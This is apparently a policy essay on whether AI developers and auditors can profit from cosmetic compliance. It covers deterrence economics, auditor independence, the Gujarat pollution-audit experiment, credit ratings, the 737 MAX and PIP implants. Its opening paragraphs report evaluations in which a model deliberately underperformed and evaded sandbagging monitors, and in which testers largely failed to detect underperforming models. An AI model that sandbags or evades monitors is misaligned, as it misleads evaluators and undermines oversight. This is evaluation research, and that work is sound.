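There is little sign so far that OpenAI's newest models underperform without being told to. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, its accuracy did not fall. In another Apollo sandbagging test, the model completely misidentified the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples, which would make it hard to game the result on purpose. But the ability seems to exist, since OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform, could do so in ways that escaped monitors built to detect sandbagging.

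Testers did badly at finding such models in an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. Taylor and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team try to identify which ones did. The testers classified one of the five correctly, and two once they were also allowed to train the models. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average.

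The models in this exercise were artificial, and real ones may differ. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models did not reason openly about underperforming, so the testers could not catch them by reading a chain of thought. A real model that reasons about its strategy may be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to the testers' methods. All the underperforming models came from a single base model, and one team of testers judged only ten models, including those in a practice round. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often testers would fail in general. It applies best to the case the researchers name, in which a malicious developer builds a model to fool the evaluators.

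The exercise shows that a careful search can fail in both directions. In the first round, the testers missed an underperforming model and accused all three sound ones. An authority that based permits on those results would have refused three honest applicants and approved an unsafe model.

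## When does cosmetic compliance pay?

Cosmetic compliance pays when it saves a developer more than the developer can expect to lose through detection. If *S* is the saving compared with making the system safe, *p* the probability of detection, and *L* the loss on detection, it pays when *S* > *pL*. Tests as unreliable as those in the UK institute's sandbagging exercise lower *p*, which makes cosmetic compliance more likely to pay.

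The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of a 1968 essay, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. Differences in costs and benefits are enough to explain why some people offend, without assuming they have unusual motives. The inequality above is the simplest case, in which the developer cares only about the average outcome. A developer would give up cosmetic compliance at a lower *p* if a single large penalty could bankrupt it.

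### A fine of 3 per cent

The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act as 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies to providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, supply misleading information, or refuse access for an evaluation.

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion can save €190 million by complying only cosmetically. Of this, €70 million is safety work it does not do, and €120 million is revenue from releasing the model eight weeks earlier. The maximum fine is €600 million, so gaming pays if the probability of detection is below 190/600, or about 32 per cent. If detection also costs the developer €1 billion in revenue because an authority suspends its permit, the figure falls to 190/1,600, or about 12 per cent. (The suspended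 permit is hypothetical, since the Act requires no certificate for general-purpose models.)

Actual fines are usually below the maximum. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the provider has made under codes of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can also reduce the amount. In this example, if the developer lost nothing else, any fine below €190 million, or 0.95 per cent of turnover, would leave it better off even if detection were certain.

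A developer that complies cosmetically has met the wording of the requirement, so an authority may discover the gap and still have no violation to punish. For this calculation, *p* therefore has to be the probability that somebody both notices and penalises the gap.

A legal ceiling on fines limits how far a legislature can make up for weak detection with heavier penalties. In Becker's model, if offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the probability of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged and saves money on enforcement. To deter the invented developer at a detection probability of 5 per cent, the loss would have to be €3.8 billion, or 19 per cent of its turnover. The EU's ceiling is too low for that unless the developer loses a great deal besides the fine.

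### What moves the terms

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Every row after the first two starts from the maximum fine plus €1 billion in lost revenue.

| Invented case | Saving (€ million) | Loss on detection (€ million) | Gaming pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine only | 190 | 600 | 32% |
| A third of the maximum fine | 190 | 200 | 95% |
| Maximum fine and suspended permit | 190 | 1,600 | 12% |
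| A rival doubles the cost of delay | 310 | 1,600 | 19% |
| The loss comes ten years later | 190 | 617 | 31% |
| One chance in five of suspension | 190 | 800 | 24% |

Early release accounts for most of the saving, so the incentive to game is strongest when a model would earn most of its money in its first months. Competitors that the law does not bind strengthen this incentive, because a developer that really complies could permanently lose customers to them during the eight weeks, as well as having its revenue delayed.

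Penalties deter less when they come later. In the ten-year row, a discount rate of 10 per cent reduces a loss of €1.6 billion to about €617 million in today's money. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* makes a similar point about the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad loan packages before 2008. The penalties were about a decade away and never threatened the agencies' survival, but the agencies would have lost market share at once if they had refused the business. A developer can face a similar delay, as Volkswagen did when it admitted its cheating about nine years after work on the engine began.

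Harm to other people enters the developer's calculation only if a court or an authority makes the developer pay for it. Scholl adds that customers may not correct this, because they do not bear the full risk either. Building buyers usually want strict fire codes, but some AI buyers might assume that the developer of a lightly checked product spends more on features.

A developer can also become too important to suspend. If hospitals and government agencies depend on its model, an official who suspends the permit shuts down their services too. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of concentrating the market further. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would also limit suspension, allowing the government to halt a model only over an imminent and very large danger. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed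 the FRONTIER Act but asked for tools that would push companies to close gaps earlier. Without such tools, a developer whose cosmetic compliance creates a slower or smaller danger would have little reason to fear a halt.

### Firms near a threshold

When a threshold is sharp, the firms close to it have the most incentive to comply cosmetically. The best figures on this come from Chinese tax policy. Before 2008, companies that spent more than 5 per cent of their sales on research and development (R&D) paid tax at 15 per cent instead of 33.

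A hypothetical company with sales of ¥100 million, profits of ¥10 million and R&D at 4.9 per cent of sales would have cut its annual tax from ¥3.3 million to ¥1.5 million by reporting another ¥100,000 of R&D. It could have spent that money on a laboratory or reclassified some office costs as R&D.

Companies responded to the threshold both by doing real research and by relabelling other expenses as R&D. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in tax records that reported R&D rose significantly in response to the policy. They estimate that relabelled expenses made up 24.2 per cent of reported R&D, and that doubling R&D would raise productivity by 9 per cent.

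The pass mark of a safety test creates a similar incentive, although the 24.2 per cent figure is not an estimate for AI. Tax inspectors can look for invoices and laboratories, whereas an authority with only a test score has less to check. A developer just short of the mark can choose between a small real improvement and a small trick, but for one far below it, the real improvement may be much more expensive than the trick.

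Thresholds that impose duties instead reward firms for staying just under them. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A developer near both limits could avoid the rules by postponing some research or booking some revenue in the following year. This would leave the public as unprotected as gaming a certificate would, although the developer would be avoiding the need for a certificate rather than gaming one.

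### Legal protection for certificate holders

The calculation so far excludes lawsuits. Suppose the unsafe system would cost the developer €100 million more in expected damages than a safe one. Gaming then saves only €90 million net. Since detection would cost the developer €1.6 billion, gaming pays only if the probability of detection is below about 6 per cent. If the certificate gives immunity from those lawsuits, the saving returns to €190 million and the threshold to 12 per cent. Immunity is also worth more to the developer of a dangerous system than to the developer of a safe one, because the dangerous system exposes its developer to more claims.

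Lawmakers can reduce this effect by removing the immunity when gaming is detected. The loss on detection then rises to €1.7 billion, but gaming still pays if the chance of detection is below about 11 per cent, nearly twice the threshold without any immunity.

Supporters reasonably argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a bargain in which companies would get protection from some liability in exchange for meeting a heightened standard of care. If the certificate is reliable, the protection goes to companies that have earned it, but the same protection makes an unreliable certificate more attractive.

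The strength of the protection varies between proposals:

- An early version of California's SB 813 offered what Pillsbury call a "certification shield", an affirmative defence against certain civil claims.
- A draft bill in Ohio would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of developers that complete verification, according to a hearing summary on Citizen Portal.
- Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot scheme in May 2026 under which verified products get "evidentiary support" in litigation, according to Fathom.

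Under California's enacted law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive. The text on GovBuddy refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed" to a recognised standard and doesn't mention the result. A court may well ask about the result anyway, but on the text alone, a developer gets some benefit from having had the audit.

### A developer that influences its own detection

*p* is fixed in the simple inequality, but *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that partly controls it. In the paper, "proxy compliance" means meeting the visible requirement exactly while doing less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

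The model has three steps:

1. The developer chooses how open its system is to inspection, and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer buys the system only if its openness reaches a fixed floor, which plays the part of a certificate.
2. The customer decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is less useful when switching to another supplier is expensive, because a customer who cannot leave has little use for evidence of a fault.
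3. Harm occurs or does not. The regulator can punish the developer only if there is evidence.

The developer's expected penalty is *F* × (*θ* − *e*) × (*p* + Δ). Here *F* is the scale of the penalty, *θ* is the chance of harm without prevention, and *e* is how much prevention reduces that chance. The term *p* is the chance that the developer's openness and the customer's monitoring produce evidence, and Δ represents independent inspection that the developer cannot block.

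The developer provides only the minimum openness required, because more would cost money and make evidence against it more likely. It then spends only as much on prevention as the expected penalty justifies. When switching is expensive, there is less monitoring and therefore less evidence, so the developer does less prevention while its paperwork looks the same.

Burnat and Davidson illustrate this with invented values, in which the chance of harm without prevention is 60 per cent.

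| Setting | Switching cost | Independent inspection (Δ) | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive switching, no independent inspection | 9 | 0 | 37% |
| Cheaper switching only | 1 | 0 | 27% |
| Cheaper switching and independent inspection | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Inspection alone removes the harm in this example, although the last row makes the combination look necessary. By the paper's formula, a Δ of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost.

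Liability for actual harm also increases prevention in the model, without relying on the evidence that the developer influences. Adding a liability of 0.2 to the equations for the first row cuts the chance of harm from 37 to about 19 per cent. A certificate that shielded the developer from that liability would undo the improvement.

The model has one developer and one period, so it leaves out competitors, the race to release first and reputation. Everyone knows the underlying risk. The customer can also see how much the developer has spent on prevention, and still buys if the system meets the floor. The model therefore explains visible shallow compliance better than it explains a developer deceiving a laboratory. Burnat and Davidson say that their example is not calibrated to data, so it supports the direction of each effect but not its size.

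### What the calculation misses

In Becker's equation, the number of offences depends on the probability of punishment, its size, and a third term that covers everything else, including income from legal activities and "law-abidingness". For a company, the third term may matter more than the other two.

*L* can include damage to reputation if somebody can estimate it in money. A developer whose customers are banks and governments probably has more to lose from a scandal than from a fine, while a developer with few rivals may lose hardly any customers.

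Personal liability is harder to account for, because a manager's incentives can differ from the company's. A manager may earn a bonus for an early launch and leave before the company pays the fine. But a manager who could go to prison, as two former Volkswagen employees may, has a strong reason to refuse a scheme that would profit the company.

Staff who object make gaming harder to organise and easier to detect. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Secrets are also hard to keep when many people know them, but the Cruise case shows that many people inside a company can know something without anyone telling the authorities.

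Some developers value safety for its own sake. If a developer values it at *V*, gaming pays only when *S* − *V* > *pL*, and the invented developer would never do it if *V* were €190 million or more. However, an authority cannot observe *V*, and developers have every reason to say they care about safety whether or not they do.

Finally, companies may not calculate whether cosmetic compliance pays, or may calculate it badly. Given what the emissions scandal cost Volkswagen, the people who approved the scheme must have thought detection very unlikely, underestimated the cost of being caught, or never considered the two together.

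## What changes when a company chooses and pays its auditor?

An auditor can profit from cosmetic compliance too. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who reports a failure may lose the client, and other developers who hear about it may hire someone more lenient. The risk of losing business can distort audits even if nobody offers a bribe or asks for a false report.

The auditor faces a calculation similar to the developer's. Suppose the auditor expects future profit *W* from the client, and an honest but unfavorable report raises the chance of losing that profit by *r*. An auditor who has already decided what to report also saves *c* by not running the tests. If a false report has a chance *q* of being exposed, and the auditor loses *D* when it is, then a false report is profitable when *rW* + *c* > *qD*.

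Suppose the client is worth $1 million in future profit to the auditor, a bad report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, the tests cost $200,000, and exposure would cost the auditor $2 million. An authority could reduce *r* to zero by assigning auditors to clients. It could also raise *q* by ordering back-checks, which independently repeat part of an audit to see whether the auditor reported truthfully.

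| Invented case | Gain from a false report | Expected loss | Does a false report pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses, 5% chance of exposure | $700,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| The authority assigns the auditor | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $700,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Both | $200,000 | $400,000 | No |

With these figures, neither reform is enough by itself, because an auditor with a guaranteed client can still skip the work, and the fear of losing a client may outweigh the fear of a back-check.

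### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A two-year field experiment in Gujarat, a fast-growing industrial state in India, tried both reforms, and two others, on working auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections were failing to control pollution. Each plant with a high potential to pollute hired and paid a certified auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

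The system had formal safeguards. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants under the old system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

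The reports clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, a form of air pollution that harms health, auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, and only 7 per cent above it. Back-checks of the same plants found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit, so the clustering cannot be explained by plants cleaning up just enough to comply in order to save money.

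The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to report a narrow pass by default than to document a very low reading properly. The reports therefore failed to identify both the cleanest plants and the dirtiest.

### The new arrangement and its effects

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to file this type of audit. For a random 233 of them, the researchers changed four things:

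1. They assigned an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund, with money raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these clients back-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced and usually came within a couple of weeks of the audit.
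4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors. The next table compares the two groups at that point. The new-system figures in the last two rows are calculated from the estimated effects.

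| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average gap between audit and back-check, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent. By the same estimates, roughly a third of all "compliant" readings were wrong under the old system, compared with about one in twelve under the new one. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

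Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this difference, because the comparison is between reports from the same firm.

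About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

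The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. Honest audits probably changed behaviour mainly at these plants because a bad result was more likely to have serious consequences there. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was up to 50 per cent over it.

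The reform did not address two other kinds of gaming. Auditors still scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters harder on the day of the visit. Between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group also filed no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the groups. Some had closed or claimed an exemption, and others chose to risk the penalty.

### Which part of the reform worked?

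The experiment measured the effect of the whole package, since every plant under the new system got all of it. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, but they offer some weaker evidence about individual parts.

Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.257 standard deviations when the bonuses began, interrupting a steady decline. This comes from comparing one year with the next, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. But auditors were already reporting higher readings at these plants in the first season, before the bonuses began, so the other three parts of the system must together have had some effect.

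The evidence for back-checks is tentative. When the colleges began to visit plants under the old system, auditors whose client had just been back-checked became more accurate at other plants under that system, apparently because they realised that someone might check their work there too.

No estimate isolates the effect of random assignment or the central fund. The case for them rests on how the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, or return some of the fee to the plant. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. If the fee did not cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor would have a reason not to measure. This argument is convincing and follows the same logic as the invented example above, but the experiment did not test it.

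The study also does not show whether the gains would last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually collude with the auditors they check. They estimate the reform's gross cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefit at about $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

### Shopping for a credit rating

In Gujarat, plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. Banks did the same with credit ratings before the financial crisis of 2008. Scholl describes how they bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate them. If an analyst thought a package did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The government had recognised these agencies, much as it would license AI verifiers under some of the proposals.

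Two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that business interests affected credit ratings. In one, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan packages more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

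Shopping among certifiers can get unsafe systems approved even if every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier mistakenly passes 10 per cent of unsafe systems, and their errors are independent. A developer that can try three certifiers and needs only one certificate has a 27 per cent chance of getting an unsafe system through (1 − 0.9³). The authority could prevent much of this by requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals.

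Banning fees that depend on the result would not stop a company from switching auditors after a bad result. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required banks to pay them up front. A bank could then no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still take its next package of mortgages to another agency.

Reputation is supposed to restrain certifiers, and sometimes it does. Scholl notes that clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm for the energy company Enron, after Enron's fraud came out. But the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. In the inequality, *D* can therefore be as large as the loss of the whole firm or smaller than the revenue from one good client.

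### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

A manufacturer has even more influence when its own employees certify its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lets selected Boeing employees do much of that work. They judge whether a design meets federal rules, while Boeing pays their salaries and makes decisions about their careers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House transportation committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing. In one example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised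 to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

The process failed through deception as well as delegation. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS, and as a result pilot manuals and training omitted the function. Fully independent certifiers might also have been deceived, but they would have had less reason to withhold the simulator result.

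The FAA has a practical reason to delegate to the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft best. An AI authority would be tempted to do the same, since most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them. The EU's internal control procedure delegates more than the FAA does, because no public agency selects or supervises the provider's employees who do the assessment.

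### Independence rules in American AI laws

The Gujarat reform changed who chose and paid the auditor. California's AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act mostly restrict other ties between the auditor and the company.

| Scheme | Who selects and pays the auditor | Main independence rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | No more than three years in a row with the same plant |
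| Gujarat, new system | A random draw selects; a central fund pays | Back-checks and pay for accuracy |
| California AB 1405 | The company, if it wants an audit | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no review of the auditor's own work |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No financial interest in each other; no payment that depends on the result |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | No financial interest in each other |
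| FRONTIER Act, assessment of the largest developers | The developer retains a licensed body | Proof of independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding |

California is strictest about people who move between companies and auditors. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, had major responsibility at the client for the subject being audited. The rule is weaker for auditors who move to a client. They may not seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit, but they may afterward, so an auditor who hopes to be hired later still has a reason to please the company. An earlier version of the bill, in the digests on CalMatters, would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit.

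Accountants in good standing with California's accountancy board are exempt from some of these rules, and the board investigates complaints against them. For other auditors, a state agency can investigate alleged violations and remove offenders from the register. The threat of removal depends on somebody noticing and reporting a problem, whereas a random back-check can happen without a complaint.

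The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) allows a developer to pay its auditor but not to make the payment, or its amount, depend on the findings. Latham & Watkins confirm that this rule is in the enacted law. The rule removes the auditor's crudest incentive to report a favourable result. But the developer needs an audit every year and can hire a different auditor next time, so *r* remains above zero.

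The Illinois amendment would also make a back-check difficult. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. The state receives a redacted report. An official who doubted a finding would have the auditor's description of its methods, but perhaps not the evidence needed to repeat the work.

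The FRONTIER Act relies more on punishing bad verifiers, and the possible loss of a licence makes *D* large. The threat works only if somebody discovers that a verified model was poorly protected, which may take years if the risk is a rare catastrophe. The bill would also require the verifier to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", according to the U.S. House of Representatives text, even though its clients would be the developers it assesses. The drafters seem to have anticipated this conflict, since *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists an annual report by the Comptroller General, the head of Congress's audit office, on whether the verifiers remain independent and how to keep them so.

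Each of these rules has some use, and a ban on shared ownership removes a conflict of interest that random assignment would leave in place. But Gujarat's old system limited repeat business and threatened auditors with decertification, and they still misreported about three readings in ten.

### Could the Gujarat reform work for AI?

In an AI version, the authority would draw an assessor from a list, a levy on developers would fund the assessor's fixed fee, and a second team would repeat a random part of the tests on the same version of the model. No one knows whether this would reduce false reports by anything like 80 per cent. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, although they believe the conflict of interest exists in every market for third-party audits.

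The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI assessments is measurement. The auditors and the colleges in Gujarat used the same technology and standard procedures, so a large, consistent gap between their readings was good evidence of false reporting. Two honest teams can get very different results from the same AI model because they give it different tools or count its cheating differently. A bonus for agreeing with the back-check could then penalize the better team, since a team that found a dangerous ability the back-check missed would be recorded as inaccurate. Back-checks and bonuses therefore suit the parts of an assessment that have a fixed procedure, such as rerunning a set of questions, better than an open-ended search for dangerous abilities.

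Random assignment also has a drawback when the auditor needs months to learn how a client works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors for periods longer than a year. A long assignment gives the auditor and developer time to become friendly, but leniency does not bring the auditor more work as long as the developer cannot influence the next assignment.

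Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms for 473 plants, while only a handful of companies build frontier models and few organisations can assess them. If there are only two assessors, a developer may often get the same one, and the authority would find it hard to strike either off the list. The regulator in Gujarat also had a record of acting when a plant's readings were bad. If honest AI audits led to no penalties and did not affect permits, they might change the reports without changing the systems.

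### Should private bodies compete to certify?

Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, wants government to set outcome-based safety standards and license private bodies to verify that developers meet them. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a similar system. Developers who opted in would receive some protection from liability, and a verifier whose clients fell short of the standards could lose its licence. The main attraction is that competing verifiers would have a reason to develop better tests, whereas a ministry may keep using its own test long after advances in models have made it outdated.

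Scholl accepts that verifiers would compete, but expects them to compete on speed and cost. A verifier that checks more than the government's minimum is slower and more expensive than its rivals, and its client doesn't need the extra checks. He also doubts Freedman's claim that such bodies could "insulate the facts" from politics, because the evidence that vaccines are safe has not kept vaccines out of politics.

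Hadfield and Clark's version partly addresses the problem of lost clients. Their private regulators could impose penalties short of withdrawing certification, so they could punish a developer and keep its business. The developer could still move to a more lenient regulator afterwards unless the rules prevented it. According to Scholl, Fathom's proposal lacks these lesser penalties.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for assessors, but Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. Auditors in the Gujarat experiment could not compete for plants, but in the second year they still competed on accuracy because their pay depended on how they ranked against one another. An AI authority could similarly preserve competition by giving more assignments to assessors who find faults that others miss. It would need a reliable way to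 tell real faults from false alarms, which is harder than comparing two dust readings.

### An industry body or a public agency?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body in July 2026. According to TechCentral, he modelled it on Finra, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund it, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them before releasing a model in the United States.

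A single body with pooled funding would end shopping for a lenient certifier, because a developer that failed would have no rival certifier to try. The funding would still come from the industry, so the companies could pressure the body together even if none could alone. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that without penalties "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He also thinks that a process limited to the companies would let governments appear to be acting. Hassabis's best answer is that the voluntary stage is temporary, and that a new body needs time to show that its tests work before anyone's permit depends on them. His plan still depends on Congress or the administration taking the second step.

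Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June for a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. An agency funded by taxpayers has no clients to lose. The 737 MAX shows how the conflict can return anyway, if the agency lacks the staff to do the work and hands it back to the manufacturer. Supporters can point out that Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegation after the crashes, and that nobody proposes to replace the FAA with competing certifiers chosen by Boeing. (Anthropic's own draft bill is more modest than Amodei's essay, since it would leave the decision to halt a model to a judge.)

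Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models itself before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that an earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Government reviewers don't depend on a developer's fee, and the NSA can use secret knowledge of real attacks that a private auditor would not have.

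Government officials may have political reasons to be harsh or lenient. After the administration used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that officials could use the same tool "against any lab, model or company that becomes inconvenient", TechCentral reports. A written standard and a right of appeal would limit this danger but not remove it. The government could also choose and pay private assessors while keeping the final decision, as in the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for federally funded research centres. Of these plans, that proposal is the closest to what the researchers did in Gujarat.

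### Too few assessors

Any of these plans needs qualified auditors. In an essay in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski argue that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that does not exist. The large accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls but lack experience with frontier models. Specialist evaluation groups understand the models, but they don't usually certify compliance, and many have research relationships with the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would profit from the profession they call for. They may also overstate the legal obstacle these relationships pose, because the Illinois law forbids financial interests, and not every research relationship involves one.

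A shortage of assessors could favour established companies. Large developers can pay more and book assessors early, while a newcomer may wait months for a certificate. Existing accounting firms would benefit too, particularly in California, where licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, opponents of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, called an earlier version of the bill premature because comprehensive standards and qualified auditors were not yet in place.

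Many of the proposals try to protect newcomers by exempting them. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act exempt smaller developers, and Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic projects. This protects a small company until it grows large enough to be covered. It then has to compete for assessors with rivals that have used them for years. A central fund with assigned assessors would help, because a large developer could not outbid a small one.

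The Malackowskis argue that demand will create the profession and so address the shortage of assessors. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products when wiring was burning down buildings. Illinois has allowed some time for this, since its first audits are not due until 2028. But a frontier model can be out of date within a year, and the systems would keep changing while new assessors learned to test them.

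## Why do supervisors miss gaming, and what helps them notice?

Even a competent auditor with no stake in the result can miss gaming. The company may know when the check will come, the auditor may accept too little evidence, or nobody may check again after approval. Some supervisors see only what the company chooses to show them, and some have too few staff who would recognise a problem. Each failure has a remedy, but fixing one often doesn't help with another.

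### PIP's breast implants

For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under an EU certificate that did not cover the gel in most of them. PIP saved millions of euros by using cheap industrial silicone in 75 per cent of its implants, according to Medical Xpress (2013). Dawn reports that PIP sold roughly 300,000 implants worldwide.

Breast implants needed a certificate from a notified body before they could be sold in the EU. *Situation update on checking procedures performed by the health authorities* (2012), a review by the French health products agency AFSSAPS, describes the arrangement. The manufacturer could choose any notified body in the EU. That body reviewed the design, audited the factory and then usually returned about once a year. It gave its audit reports to the manufacturer, and had to send them to the authority that had appointed it only if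 that authority asked.

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, so the authority entitled to ask was German. TÜV says it made more than a dozen on-site audits, according to Clinica's *10,000 pages of PIP docs and more than a dozen on-site audits*. None uncovered the industrial gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later admitted telling employees to hide it from inspectors, according to Richards's *Breast Implants Arrest Made*.

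The French authorities also inspected PIP, but rarely. In a June 2001 inspection, soon after PIP began selling silicone implants, they found a significant number of discrepancies. They accepted the company's explanations, its samples passed the laboratory tests, and they scheduled no further inspection. From 2002 to 2008 they relied on reports of ruptures and other complications, because TÜV did not forward its annual reports, according to AFSSAPS's *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*.

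In 2009 complications rose, a surgeon alerted AFSSAPS, and somebody denounced PIP. The agency summoned the company, found some of its answers inconsistent, and sent two inspectors in March 2010. One of the inspectors told the court that the agency had announced the visit in advance because it wanted to understand the implant ruptures and did not yet suspect fraud, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

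The inspectors had a photograph of drums of undeclared silicone oil at the site. On the first day, everything looked normal. On the second, at another site, they looked through the fence and saw containers labelled with a material they did not recognize. The labels were gone by the time they walked in, but the inspectors eventually found labels for an industrial oil. Mas and his head of development said they had used it for about a thousand samples, but the inspectors estimated the quantity at nine tonnes, which would have meant nine kilos per implant.

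The inspector told the court that he might not have found the oil without the photographs. AFSSAPS saw no obvious reason to think that a surprise inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud. The agency had an interest in saying so, since it had not visited for almost nine years, but people who can remove labels within minutes could probably hide the fraud during some surprise visits.

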